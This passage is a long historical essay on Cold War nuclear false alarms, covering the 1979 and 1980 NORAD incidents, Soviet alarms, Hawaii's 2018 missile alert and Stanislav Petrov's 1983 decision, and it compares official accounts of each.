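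GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the programme behind that decision. By 1981 the 427M system consisted of 84 computers running more than ten million instructions. It was due to reach initial operational capability, the milestone at the end of testing, in 1976, but the date had slipped to November 1981, so NORAD was relying on the system while still developing it. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was not designed to process data as it arrived, so NORAD's programmers had to write more complicated software to compensate. At one stage eight contractors were working on the system under four Air Force contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD.

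The auditors attributed the alarm to faulty procedures, not to these problems. But a late and complicated system needed extensive testing, and NORAD had nowhere to do it except on the live system. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility in Colorado Springs, away from the mountain, with computers that did the same job as the live ones. GAO concluded that this type of false alarm should not recur. Physical separation is a much stronger safeguard than Brown's rule about advance warning, because it works even if nobody understands how the test data reached the live system the first time.

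### Colonel Odom's call at 4 a.m.

Five weeks before the November alarm, a radar caused a smaller one at the White House. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Odom and connected him to a Threat Assessment Conference because the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had indicated an SLBM launch.

Odom described the call to Brzezinski the same day, in a memo published as Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. (The SIOP was the American plan for nuclear war.) He found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a further conference, NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The staff considered it but held off. No second radar had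 confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing.

The duty officer therefore departed from the procedure and was right. The reasoning was also sound, since the missing second detection and the missing explosion were both evidence against an attack. The predicted point of impact was another reason for doubt, although Odom does not mention it as one. It was in the Pacific, 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast, where a nuclear missile would have had little to hit.

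The phrase "high confidence" was part of the difficulty. A few weeks earlier another radar, PARCS, had also reported a track with high confidence. Odom noted that this was accurate, because the radar was correctly following an object falling out of orbit. A radar crew can be justified in trusting its equipment without knowing that the object on the screen is a missile. Someone who has just been woken up could easily mistake confidence in the equipment for confidence that a missile is coming.

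GAO attributes the Mount Hebo alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. This is now the standard explanation, but officials were slow to reach it. Two days after the call, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, Odom (1979) reported that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look "less probable", and that the cause might remain uncertain indefinitely. The software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. The radar was an old model, the FSS-7, nicknamed the "Fuzzy-7". In 1980 the Air Force's inspector general reviewed nine programmes to build warning sensors and command centres, and judged only the FSS-7 and the 427M, the sources of the October and November alarms, to be failures.

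Officials gave different accounts of how often such alarms occurred. In March 1978 Brzezinski told Carter, in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), that there had been only seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD's commander had assessed "no" confidence in every one. Odom wrote that the White House switchboard alerted him at the lowest warning level two or three times a year. Presumably Odom was counting calls, including those that NORAD soon explained, while Brzezinski counted only the more serious cases.

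### Who woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about the November alarm involves another night-time call. Robert Gates, who worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary, heard it from Brzezinski and retells it in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski told him to make sure that SAC was launching its planes, and waited for confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. According to Gates, someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

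The November alarm happened mid-morning in Washington, which conflicts with the 3 a.m. time in Gates's account. UPI (2019) wrongly resolves the contradiction by saying that NORAD's analysts also saw the missiles on their monitors at 3 a.m. Some details of Gates's account fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 better, but others fit it worse.

| Gates's account | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
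| Call at 3 a.m. | Alarm at about 10:50 a.m. | Alarm in the early morning |
| 250 missiles, then 2,200 | About 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them SLBMs | 2 SLBMs, then 200 |
| Exercise data in the computer | Test data in the computer | Faulty chip |
| Other sensors detect no launches | The same | The same |

The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written three days after the June alarm, places it in the early morning. Odom was certainly on the line that night, as the National Security Archive quotes his comment on the June conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". This does not establish that he also telephoned Brzezinski. The missile counts also hint at the June alarm, because its fault put twos where there should have been zeros, and 2,200 is the sort of number that would result.

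Most likely, Brzezinski was woken in June 1980, and he or Gates later attached the more famous cause to the story. Odom's call in October 1979 came at about the right hour, but it concerned a single missile, and his memo shows that nobody had put Brzezinski on the line. The story is also second-hand, and Gates published it in 1996, more than 15 years after the events. It is reasonable evidence that Brzezinski once expected to have to tell a president about a Soviet attack, but poor evidence about what happened on 9 November.

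The *New York Times* reported at the time that the November warning had not seemed urgent enough for anyone to notify top officials. The National Security Archive's 2012 account treats that as misleading because of the call to Brzezinski. If the call came in June instead, the newspaper may have been right.

### Brezhnev's protest

On 13 or 14 November (American documents give both dates), the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from the Soviet leader to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. In the *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents. He also raised the reports that neither Carter nor the defense secretary had heard about the alarm at the time, which particularly worried Moscow.

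Carter's advisers disagreed about how to take Brezhnev's message. NATO was due to decide on 12 December whether to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union was campaigning against the plan. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden motives. In a memo released by the State Department (1979), he asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn that a Soviet false alarm had sent up a dozen planes. He added that such alarms were not rare and the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

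The two views are compatible, since the Soviet government could exploit the incident and still be frightened by it. The question about the mechanism was fair, and NORAD could not answer it. The Americans chose the sharp reply, and on 4 December a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviet side replied that it had acted out of "profound and natural concern", not to start a polemic.

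Carter privately agreed with one of Brezhnev's complaints. He wrote on his copy of Brown's memo, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram briefing the NATO allies, was more reassuring. It stressed that every command had identified the data as false within six minutes and the fighters carried no nuclear weapons. It attributed their take-off to "an alert prior to that time". Sagan reads this as a claim that the fighters took off because of an earlier, separate alert, which would be untrue. The phrase may only mean that they took off before the six minutes were up.

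### A demonstration for a visitor

A Soviet false alarm like the one Shulman imagined had already happened, apparently without American officials knowing. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes two cases in which Soviet warning computers treated test data as real.

On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show the visitor how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling higher headquarters. The training data represented a missile attack from China. The radar site sent an alarm to every command centre above it, including the General Staff's in Moscow. The headquarters of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a Soviet computer processed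 calibration data, the trajectory of an American missile, as if it were a real launch.

Neither alarm led anyone to start the procedure for a retaliatory launch. Podvig argues that Soviet officers knew their warning system was unreliable and would have been unlikely to take irreversible steps based on its warnings alone. He also points out that the Soviet record is fragmentary and comes mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. It is therefore unclear how the army headquarters recognised the 1978 alarm as false, though a telephone call to the radar site would have been enough.

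The commander's demonstration and the NORAD test shared a basic weakness in that people were using the same computer to practise for an attack and to detect one. This breached procedure at the Soviet site but was normal at NORAD, because there was no money for a second computer.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. It told them to seek immediate shelter and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." North Korea had tested long-range missiles the previous year, and Hawaii had recently begun preparing the public for an attack, so the message was easy to believe.

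The alert came from the state's emergency management agency, not from NORAD or any military sensor. An early press account in the AI Incident Database attributed it to an employee who had meant to choose the test option from a drop-down menu but picked the real one by mistake. This explanation was wrong, as was the first explanation of the 1979 alarm, which also blamed one person's mistake, the "wrong tape". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated and reported in April 2018 that the employee had chosen the live alert on purpose, believing that the attack was real.

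The night-shift supervisor had decided to run a drill without notice as the day shift took over. At 8:05 a.m. the supervisor telephoned the day-shift officers, pretending to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. The recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but departed from the agency's script by also including the text of a real alert, with the sentence "This is not a drill." The day-shift supervisor knew that a drill was planned but thought it was for the outgoing night shift, and so was not supervising the officers who received the call.

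The other officers understood that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal later reported in a written statement hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 this officer followed the training for a real attack, selecting the live alert and clicking "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

That confirmation prompt was the last safeguard. It might catch an accidental click, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would confirm the alert. The software used the same wording for tests and live alerts, and it did not require a second person to approve either. Nobody had to confirm the threat with Pacific Command before the message went out to the whole state.

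Within about three minutes of the alert, the agency had confirmed with Pacific Command that there had been no launch. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped the networks from sending it again but did not remove the message from phones or tell people it was false. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20, then consulted federal officials about whether it could send one through the emergency system. It had no procedure for correcting a false alert and no message ready, so staff had to write one. The correction reached phones at 8:45, which was 38 minutes after the alert. A missile from North Korea takes about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii.

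In 1979 a machine made the error and people checked it. The warning had to pass officers at several command posts, some with their own line to the sensors, before anyone could have acted on it with nuclear weapons. In Hawaii in 2018, the human in the loop made the error, and the software sent the alert as instructed. It could not have caught the mistake because it had no information about whether a missile existed.

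The difference arises partly because a public alert has to go out fast and a needless one does far less harm than a nuclear launch, so it makes sense to demand less proof. But a second officer's approval would have taken only seconds. Hawaii introduced that requirement afterwards, along with a ready-made correction message. A second approval would probably have prevented this alert, since the others in the room knew they were hearing a drill. It would be less useful if a recording convinced everyone who heard it, because the second officer would be relying on the same evidence as the first. A call back to Pacific Command would cover that case too.

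## The faulty chip of June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at SAC headquarters in Nebraska falsely showed missiles heading for the United States. The cause this time was a failing component at NORAD, rather than test data fed into the system. The component was corrupting the numbers in NORAD's messages to the other command posts. Officers at every post worked out within minutes that the warning was false, but they took about 33 minutes to end the alert.

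### The record of 3 June

Defense Secretary Brown described the alarm to President Carter four days later, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD's chronology is in Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper from that July. The table combines both accounts with what Hart and Goldwater learned from the officers involved. Times are in minutes from the first false warning at SAC.

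| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| −4 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles marked as no threat |
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 SLBMs and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| About 4 | SAC's display has cleared and NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. The crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
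| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs, apparently detected by the BMEWS radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Threat Assessment Conference |
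| 26 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 28 | Atlantic Command mistakenly reports signs of SLBMs |
| 29 | NORAD formally answers "no" |
| 32 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC's duty controller had orders to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC had already telephoned NORAD, which reported no sign of a launch. Neither Brown nor Budura mentions that call. If events happened in the order the senators give, the controller sent the crews out knowing that the display was probably wrong. SAC's commander soon had the crews shut down their engines, according to a Defense Department fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded two days later.

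The Pentagon's response is harder to explain. Its duty officer called the first conference after NORAD had told SAC that the sensors had detected nothing, and the more serious Threat Assessment Conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post was by then convinced the data was wrong. They write that the duty officer called the second conference "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everybody knew there was no threat.

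But a Threat Assessment Conference also set off precautions. Pacific Command launched an aircraft from which its commanders could direct their forces if an attack destroyed their headquarters. Hart and Goldwater write that it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, while Budura puts the launch three minutes before NORAD's formal "no". Both accounts can be right if Budura's time, minute 26, is when the order went out, because the crew needed about seven minutes to get into the air. The aircraft would then have taken off just as the alert was ending. It stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

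The president's emergency aircraft near Washington taxied into position for take-off but went no further, and it is unclear when. According to the fact sheet, the aircraft moved in response to the first report of a large number of SLBMs, which would put this in the opening minutes, and the Pentagon held it back because the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's own consoles. But Brown told Carter that only SAC's command post was showing a warning in those minutes, and that 200 SLBMs appeared on the Pentagon's consoles only at minute 12. Either the aircraft moved later than the fact sheet implies, or the sheet is wrong about whose consoles had cleared.

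The accounts agree much more closely on the intervals between events than on the clock times. The senators put the start at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, while Budura puts it at 5:25, which fits neither Washington nor Greenwich time. The extent of the alert is also in some doubt. The *New York Times* reported that missile crews went on higher alert and that submarine crews heard about the warning, but the National Security Archive points out that the Defense Department's account from that week mentions neither.

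Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, gave the secretary of state a very different figure for how long the alarm had lasted: about three minutes. This is probably the time officers needed to recognise the warning as false, which Brown put at two to three minutes. The memo does not mention the further half-hour they needed to end the alert.

### The same fault on 28 May and 6 June

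The fault had already appeared once, on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the alternate command post in Maryland briefly displayed 9,000. The displays at NORAD and the Pentagon showed no missiles. Nobody called a conference or alerted any crews, because the numbers disappeared before anyone could act on them. NORAD began an investigation but had not found the cause six days later. The public did not learn of this episode for decades.

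After the 3 June incident, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980) that the Defense Department did not yet know what had triggered the display. The department was "sufficiently disturbed" to set up a panel of experts under William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, to review the whole system.

Meanwhile NORAD's engineers installed a software trap to catch false data before it went out. They also ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping that the fault would recur and reveal its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap failed to stop the false data. NORAD was looking for the fault on equipment that was still sending messages to SAC and the Pentagon, only seven months after test data on the live system had caused the alarm of November 1979.

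SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 missiles and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first number appeared, SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft to start engines, and the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference. NORAD gave its "no" a minute and a half later, and the conference ended after about two minutes. Nobody called a Threat Assessment Conference, and the president's emergency aircraft did not move, according to a White House memo written that day.

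The Pentagon therefore handled the second alarm much better than the first, but SAC's response is harder to defend. Since 3 June, the three command centres had kept open a secure telephone line that the Defense Department had set up so that officers could override false computer warnings at once. SAC also had less reason to hurry than on 3 June, because the display showed ICBMs, which would take much longer to arrive than SLBMs. Waiting for NORAD's answer would have delayed the crews by 90 seconds.

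SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false number appeared, 13 minutes after the conference had closed. Budura's chronology suggests that SAC was waiting for its display to stop showing false numbers, which happened at minute 14, although everyone had agreed ten minutes earlier that the display was wrong.

### How zeros became twos

NORAD's main computers analysed the sensor data correctly throughout. The fault was in a multiplexer, a separate device that formatted the results as messages and sent them to SAC, the Pentagon, the alternate command post and Canada's military headquarters in Ottawa. It sent messages continuously, even when there was nothing to report, so that the recipients could see that the line was working.

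This line-check message had the same format as a report of a real attack, but with zeros in place of the number of ICBMs or SLBMs. When an integrated circuit in the multiplexer began to fail, it turned some of the zeros into twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors occurred at random and affected different parts of the message and different command posts at different times, so one post's display could show SLBMs while another's showed ICBMs or nothing.

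The faulty circuit was a 74175 chip, which cost 46 cents. One wrong binary digit would have been enough to turn a zero (0000) into a two (0010). This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May and the 6 reported on 6 June would each require two wrong digits, since nine is 1001 and six is 0110.

Engineers could never reproduce the failure on demand. In mid-June a Pentagon task force still called the chip only the most likely cause. On 12 July, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. This seems to contradict the senators' account that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June, but the National Security Archive suggests that only later attempts failed, which could easily happen with an intermittent fault. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's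 pins as a cause, and one of them, by Ford Aerospace, concluded that the chip itself was responsible.

The broken chip produced a warning of nuclear war because the line check looked like an attack report with the numbers set to zero, so almost any corruption of the numbers would look like an attack. If the line check had only confirmed that the circuit was working, the same fault would probably have produced gibberish.

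NORAD also could not see what it was sending. Its own display received the data by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, so it never showed a false missile. Unlike in November 1979, NORAD's display did not depend on the faulty part, so NORAD's denials were real evidence that there was no attack. But they did not explain SAC's numbers, so an officer at SAC who heard that NORAD's screen was blank had to consider which of the two screens was broken.

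### Why the officers did not believe it

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for concluding that the data was false:

- The sensors had not detected any missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any logical pattern or sequence that an attack would produce.
- The command posts were receiving very different numbers.

The strongest reason to doubt the warning was that the sensors showed no launches. Officers could see the data from their direct sensor lines on the same boards as the computer's output, and Brown told Carter that this had made them suspect a false alarm from the beginning. Satellites that were working normally were very unlikely to miss 200 launches. SAC had no direct line to the BMEWS radars that had supposedly detected the 2,020 ICBMs, but it did have data from the satellites, which should have detected those launches too.

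The other two reasons depended on the fault being crude. A display of 220 missiles that have already landed is easy to reject when nothing has exploded. But if the fault had sent the same believable number to every post and then raised it steadily, officers would have seen no illogical pattern and no disagreement between posts. The simulated attack of November 1979 had been nearly that convincing.

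Disagreement between posts was also a less certain sign of a fault than it appeared. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, his 1985 testimony to Congress, GAO head Charles Bowsher explained that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process data identically, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had known this since 1980, and five years later about half of the differences remained. Officers in a real attack might also have seen some disagreement, although not one as large as 2,020 missiles at one post and none at another.

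### Whether the human part worked

Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had correctly evaluated the machine's false information and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They rejected any suggestion that the country had been close to nuclear war. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft would have very few minutes to escape a real attack, and senior officials would have had to make many further decisions before the bombers could leave on a nuclear mission.

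Brown took much the same view of the people involved but was more worried about the computers. In the first memo to Carter, he called the situation "very serious" and admitted that the failures had further weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. He was still confident that the "human safeguards" had worked well, and wrote in a second memo the following week that there was "no chance" of anyone taking irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information.

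The second memo also defended SAC. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to get those on the ground ready to take off whenever a warning came, however improbable it seemed. Brown noted that crews sometimes also did this in response to Soviet test launches, and that they routinely started engines in training.

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, concludes from the same documents that the officers kept treating the display as something that required a response, even though they could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack. They had checklists to complete, and kept following them after they had stopped believing the numbers. Podvig sees no good reason for either of the conferences on 3 June, and considers the senators far too generous in accepting that the duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference to end the alarm. The officers had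 no procedure for a display that they distrusted and could not explain, and apparently did not feel free to invent one.

Podvig accepts that sending crews to their aircraft was reversible and arguably reasonable on 3 June, but is more critical of SAC for doing it again on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. Podvig sees the underlying cause as the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which had shaped both the written procedures and the judgement of the people who were supposed to correct them. Podvig adds that an AI-generated assessment could make matters worse, because calling NORAD might not settle anything if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its result.

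The two readings differ partly because they address different questions. Hart, Goldwater and Brown asked whether a false display could lead to a launch, and nothing that happened in June came close. Podvig asks whether people who have recognised a false alarm can stop responding to it, and on 3 June that took half an hour. Brown's "no chance" still goes further than the evidence. The two alarms showed absurd numbers while the sensors detected no attack, so they show that officers could reject an obvious error but give little evidence of how they would handle a more plausible one. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan argues that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip when the design of the command system was also at fault.

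The senators thought the checklists essential in a real attack, when officers under enormous pressure would need procedures worked out in advance. But they doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and asked whether training gave officers the right balance between following procedure and using judgement. Their main fear was nearly the opposite of Podvig's. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data was false, and wondered whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began with some stray data. A procedure that lets officers dismiss a suspicious warning more quickly might help an enemy who planted the data.

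SAC's precautions may also have been less harmless than the senators believed. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, which the Americans would then detect. An official would not rule this out and could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. Bartholomew expected a complaint from Moscow, and on 16 June Ambassador Dobrynin asked Secretary of State Edmund Muskie about the alerts. Muskie replied that the "interposition of human judgment" meant there was no danger of war. His reply addressed the fear of a mistaken American launch, but a Soviet officer might still have misread American bombers starting their engines.

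William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, thought the problem was the president's ten-minute deadline for a decision. His memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, compared the American nuclear war plan to the German and Russian mobilisation plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. It recommended strengthening the command system so that it could survive a large attack and the president could respond "at a time of our choosing". Without the ten-minute deadline, a half-hour of confusion in the command posts would be much less dangerous.

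Odom also wanted an outside commission to investigate, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". A month later, Odom argued against a White House study of accidental nuclear war. The Defense Department had already done a large study, and in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, Odom (1980) warned that another might lead to debates the administration could not win about the command system's weaknesses. Odom had asked the president to correct those same weaknesses in June.

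### What NORAD and SAC changed

NORAD first switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided the faulty device altogether. Hart and Goldwater list four main corrections after that:

- New software followed each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- NORAD installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts.
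- The line-check message got a new format that reported only the state of the circuit and contained no missile numbers. If the equipment did send a message with missile numbers, an alarm would sound at NORAD.
- SAC's duty officer no longer had to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors first.

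The new software included a cyclic redundancy check, a standard way of detecting corrupted messages. The sender calculates a short number from the contents of the message and attaches it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if the results differ, the message has changed on the way. The check works only if the sender calculates the number before the fault can occur. If NORAD had calculated it after the multiplexer turned zeros into twos, the results would have matched and the check would have passed a false count of 200 missiles. It therefore mattered that the new software covered the preparation of the message as well as its transmission.

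Only the fourth correction changed what people had to do; the first three dealt with the equipment. It was also a substantial concession to critics of SAC's procedure. Hart and Goldwater had called SAC's immediate response appropriate and necessary, and Brown had told Carter that any warning must lead SAC to raise the bombers' readiness. Yet by July, according to Budura, SAC was to wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack directly. The military was already restricting this immediate response in the week that Brown defended it. The Joint Chiefs' staff sent out interim procedures on 12 June and went over them with the commands by telephone the next day, according to an official's memo to Brown.

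Under the new rule, officers checked the best evidence before they acted. Had the rule been in force on 6 June, the crews would have stayed in their quarters. But it would also have caused a short delay in responding to a real attack, and it made SAC more dependent on the direct sensor lines. If those lines failed, SAC would have to rely on NORAD's assessment.

Four Air Force commands shared responsibility for managing or developing the warning system. Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted to put its resources under one commander, although they found no evidence that the divided management had contributed to the June alarms. They recommended that deciding whether an attack was under way remain separate from responding to it. They also complained that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, so that equipment was usually out of date before anyone used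 it. GAO disagreed in 1981, finding that the procurement rules need not delay the replacements.

The same GAO report concluded that the changes to NORAD's messages and error checks should prevent a repeat of the June alarms. By September 1985, NORAD had dealt with the specific faults of 1979 and 1980, but Bowsher testified that month that "false events have not stopped". He gave no figures and did not describe the new events, so it is impossible to tell how serious they were. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without leading to alert measures, which suggests that officers were dismissing them at an earlier stage.

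Bowsher was more worried about the original alarms than the senators had been, and testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". By 1985 NORAD had equipment that could bypass its main computers, so a failure in the communications section could no longer bring down the whole system. But NORAD was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply for the computers. Without one, a cut in commercial power could shut the system down for five or six minutes until the secondary source took over. The Defense Department had promised to replace the computers by 1987, but now told the GAO that the new ones would not be ready before 1992.

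## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet control centre reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The data came from a new system of warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told headquarters that the alarm was false. He was right. It is doubtful that a nuclear war depended on his answer, although many people now credit him with preventing one.

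### Satellites that looked sideways

The Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched the edge of the Earth rather than looking down at its surface as American ones do. A missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out there against the black of space. The shallow angle was also supposed to prevent false alarms. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of it.

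Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, gives more practical reasons for the design. Soviet engineers lacked sensors that could pick out a missile's plume against the ground. A satellite in a fixed position above the United States would also have been out of sight of any control station on Soviet territory. The military wanted Oko to detect only ICBMs launched from the United States, not submarine missiles, which it did not consider a serious threat to Soviet strategic forces on their own.

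Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 km above the Earth to 39,700 km and back, twice a day. It could detect a missile's plume against space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile, so it was useful for about six hours a day. Four satellites were therefore just enough for a continuous watch. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch at once and the Sun was less likely to blind them all.

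The Oko satellite system had formally entered service only in December 1982, nine months before the alarm. Of its first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried an explosive charge that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground. Such explosions had destroyed 11 of 31 satellites by 1983, when engineers removed the charges.

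The computers at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south-west of Moscow, determined what counted as a launch and raised the alarm without human confirmation. Operators could also look at a picture from the satellites' smaller telescopes, but this was only an auxiliary channel.

### Sunlight over Montana

The usual explanation of the alarm comes from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), which reconstructed the positions of the satellite and the Sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit over northern Europe. By the paper's calculation, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a major ICBM base in Montana, would have pointed to the Sun. High clouds over Montana could then have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and they would have been above much of the air that was supposed to absorb it. The computer would have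 counted another launch each time a new cloud caught the Sun.

The three researchers call this a "guess", and the angles do not quite match. Just after midnight in Moscow it was early afternoon in Montana, where the Sun would have been roughly 35 to 40 degrees above the horizon. A level cloud would have reflected sunlight upwards at the same angle, well above a satellite that was within 12 degrees of the horizon. The Sun, the base and the satellite cannot have formed a straight line in space, though they may have lined up on a map. But clouds also scatter light in other directions, so sunlight is still a plausible cause.

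Separate evidence supports this explanation. According to Podvig, a Soviet commission investigated the alarm and reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions. Both the sunlight and the software's failure to handle it would then have contributed to the alarm.

Forden and colleagues also point out that in 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic, which gave it a second angle on the American missile fields. This is weaker support than it seems, because the Soviet Union had registered that position in 1981, two years before the alarm, and Podvig notes that a satellite there also kept the system working when others failed.

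### Petrov's five minutes

Most of what is known about events in the control room comes from Petrov's own interviews, some given decades later. He was standing in for a sick colleague that night, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. When the siren sounded, a red panel lit up with the word "launch", and the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that he sat for a few seconds unable to move. The siren went off again a minute later. After the fifth reported launch, the panel changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

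The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. This was little reason to believe the warning, because the system was apparently working as programmed. A check for broken parts would not reveal that the program mistook a certain kind of light for a rocket.

Accounts of the next check differ. Podvig writes that the visual picture did not confirm a launch. The BBC reports that "satellite radar operators" told Petrov they had registered no missiles. The satellites carried telescopes, not radars, so this is probably the same visual check. But Chatham House writes that poor weather made visual confirmation impossible. The difference matters because the absence of a visible plume is evidence against a launch only if the picture was clear.

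Chatham House also reports that readings from other Oko satellites matched the first warning. If so, the explanation that one satellite saw a reflection would be hard to sustain, because satellites in different positions should not all catch the same glint. Podvig does not mention matching readings in his account.

Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He decided less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to a note added to a magazine reprint (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*). Petrov told the BBC that he knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had exploded.

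The computers had probably already passed the warning on when Petrov telephoned headquarters and told them how to interpret it. In many retellings, though, he saved the world by keeping the warning to himself. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on, and the BBC article opens by saying that he decided not to report it, but then describes his telephone call.

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. If he felt that way at the time, his report to headquarters was much more confident than he was, because he told the officers there that the system had malfunctioned and did not mention his doubt.

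The army gave Petrov no award, and he received a reprimand for errors in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat. In a 2004 interview quoted by Chatham House, he said that if the army had decorated him, others would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers.

### Would his reasons have held in a real attack?

Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. All of them supported the correct conclusion that night, but some would also have supported dismissing a real attack.

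Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm was that nobody starts a war with five missiles. His training had taught him to expect a massive strike. Suppose that nine in ten false alarms would show five missiles or fewer, but only one in ten real attacks would begin that way. The low count would then divide the odds of a real attack by nine. With the illustrative crisis figures used earlier, the probability would fall from 15% to 2%.

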